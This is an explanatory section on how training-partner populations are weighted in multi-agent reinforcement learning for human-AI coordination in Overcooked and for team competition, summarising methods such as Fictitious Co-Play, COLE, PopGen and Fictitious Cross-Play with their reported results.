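Training with weak partners therefore helped even when the test partner was skilled. It also helped when the partner was human. In an online study with 114 participants, Fictitious Co-Play delivered more soups than the version trained without earlier checkpoints. It also outperformed agents trained through self-play, in a jointly trained population, or with a model of human play, and participants preferred it to all three.

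A half-trained solver in a deployed uniform mixture does harm because it makes some of the decisions. In Fictitious Co-Play, the weak policies only provide practice and never act for the finished agent. Suppose a cook can either wait for the partner to bring a plate or do both jobs:

| Plan | With an expert | With a novice |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the plate | 10 | 0 |
| Do both jobs | 6 | 6 |

An agent trained only with experts learns to wait, so it scores 0 with a novice. If two-thirds of its partners are novices, it averages 3.3 by always waiting and 6 by always doing both jobs. An agent that can recognise its partner averages 7.3 by waiting only for experts.

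If an agent recognises its partner at once, its best plan with that partner doesn't depend on the population weights. The weights matter while the agent is still working out who its partner is, and when it has too little training to learn a good response to everyone. Leaving out a type of partner is worse than giving it the wrong weight, because the agent gets no practice with that type.

### Giving difficult partners more weight

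Equal weights let an agent raise its average by doing even better with easy partners while neglecting difficult ones. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore rank the partners from easiest (1) to hardest (n) according to the agent's current scores with them:

probability of partner i = rank_i^β ÷ Σ_j rank_j^β

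With three partners, β = 0 gives equal weights, β = 1 gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and β = 2 gives 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. As β grows, training concentrates on the hardest partner, so the goal shifts from maximizing average performance towards maximizing worst-case performance. Zhao and colleagues combine this weighting with a bonus for variety among the partners, and report that both help in their ablations.

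A low score can mean that a partner follows an unfamiliar convention, which the agent could learn, or that the partner is incompetent. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, so an untrained partner may keep a high weight long after the agent has learned all it can from that partner.

In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead base the weights on how well the partners work with one another. Their method, COLE, grows a population as PSRO does and gives more weight to policies that coordinate badly with the rest. It measures this with the Shapley value, a policy's average contribution when policies join a group in random order. COLE also mixes in some self-play.

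Li and colleagues compared agents trained only with difficult partners to agents trained with one quarter self-play. The agents trained without self-play did better with a model of human play in some kitchens, but scored much lower when paired with themselves. With expert partners in one demanding kitchen, they averaged 46 points, compared with 86 for the agents trained with self-play.

They also replaced the Shapley value with a simpler measure based on average payoffs, leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. These are the scores with the model of human play, averaged over both starting positions:

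| Kitchen | Average-payoff weights | Shapley weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 133 | 146 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 158 | 149 |
| Coordination Ring | 98 | 129 |
| Forced Coordination | 24 | 46 |
| Counter Circuit | 58 | 82 |

This is unusually direct evidence that the weighting rule matters, although the comparison doesn't include equal weights. The differences in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit look too large to be due to chance, if the reported spreads are standard deviations. The paper calls them standard errors, but the figures for the two starting positions combine as standard deviations would. The other three differences could be noise.

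In a study with 130 participants, COLE did better than four other agents, including Fictitious Co-Play, in three of the five kitchens. In Coordination Ring, it did slightly worse than the method of Zhao and colleagues. That agent always moved anticlockwise, and this predictability partly made up for its inflexibility because people could easily adapt to it.

### Choosing partners that resemble people

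The partners that are hardest to work with aren't necessarily the ones an agent is likely to meet. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model to generate new partners, then uses a small amount of human data to decide which ones to sample. This version got the best results with new human players. Weighting can't add a strategy that the population lacks, however. One population had no partners that cooked with tomatoes, so neither the agent trained on it nor the one trained on partners generated from it worked well with people.

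Uniform sampling gives a common style too much weight if many partners are near-copies of each other. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) groups generated partners into strategy types and controls how often each group is sampled during training, which could reduce this problem.

Equal weights are still in use. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) samples uniformly from 16 partners, including some saved partway through training.

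*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ranking rule of Zhao and colleagues, but its training partners are programs written by a language model. In Overcooked tests with scripted partners that no agent had met in training, the average score with each agent's worst partner was 31.2 for PopGen, 2.3 for the method of Zhao and colleagues and 0 for Fictitious Co-Play. The first two methods use the same ranking rule, so the difference between them probably comes from the training partners. PopGen's score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6.

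Another PopGen experiment kept the pool at eight partners but varied the number of distinct programs from one to eight, filling the remaining places with copies. With one or two distinct programs, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case score rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. Average scores improved little beyond four programs, so a few distinct partners were enough for most of what this test required.

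PopGen has not yet been tried with people, and results with artificial partners may not carry over. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that Fictitious Co-Play got worse when the test partners were generated by a different procedure. Agents trained with partners that have human-like limits on perception and movement did not get worse, but the paper's study with people is still to come. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) adds variety by changing the environment as well as the partners, both when creating the population and when training the final agent.

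### Teams that compete with other teams

In football, teammates share an objective that is opposed to the other team's. If each team acts as a single player, this is a two-player zero-sum game and the usual guarantees apply. However, most learning methods improve each teammate separately.

In *Fictitious Cross-Play*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between teams of two. Each teammate picks 0 or 1. Two 0s make rock, two 1s make scissors, and one of each makes paper. (The paper's rules swap paper and scissors, but its argument works only with this version.) If everyone picks 1, both teams play scissors. A player who switches alone turns their team's move into paper, which loses. If both teammates switched, they would play rock and win. Everyone picking 1 is therefore an equilibrium between individuals but not between teams.

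Self-play and fictitious self-play both got stuck there. For a related game with N players per team, Xu and colleagues prove that a broad class of self-play methods, started at random, fails to reach the team equilibrium with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast as N grows. PSRO trains against a fixed opponent, which succeeds from more starting points. But it has to train each new team from scratch to avoid getting stuck in the same way, and that takes a lot of computation.

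Fictitious Cross-Play trains two kinds of team together:

- A main team plays itself 20% of the time. Otherwise it plays its own past versions and a population of counter-teams. It keeps its skills from one round to the next.
- In each round, a new counter-team trains against past versions of the main team, starting from scratch or from an early checkpoint. It looks for joint changes of play that the main team has missed.

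In large games, the main team meets each opponent in proportion to how often that opponent beats it, so it practises most against its hardest opponents. A counter-team instead weights each opponent by its win rate against that opponent multiplied by its loss rate. An opponent it beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, while one it beats 10% of the time gets 0.09. A new counter-team therefore mostly meets opponents near its own level and moves on to harder ones as it improves.

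Xu and colleagues tested the method in a three-against-three battle game, estimating exploitability by training new opposing teams:

| Method | Estimated exploitability | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Cross-Play | 10.6 ± 2.7 | 1832 |
| Fictitious self-play | 21.2 ± 1.9 | 1627 |
| PSRO, Nash weights | 22.5 ± 1.7 | 1544 |
| PSRO, uniform weights | 24.6 ± 3.4 | 1495 |

Fictitious Cross-Play was clearly ahead on both exploitability and Elo rating, which summarises results against the other methods. The gap in exploitability between Nash and uniform weights was within the noise. Fictitious Cross-Play's teams learned to wait and then attack together, whereas self-play teams stayed at the edge of the map. In simulated eleven-a-side football, Fictitious Cross-Play won more than 94% of matches against both the hardest built-in team and Tikick, an earlier agent trained partly by imitation.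 The method differs from PSRO in its weights, counter-teams and continuous training of the main team, so these results don't show how much the weights contributed.
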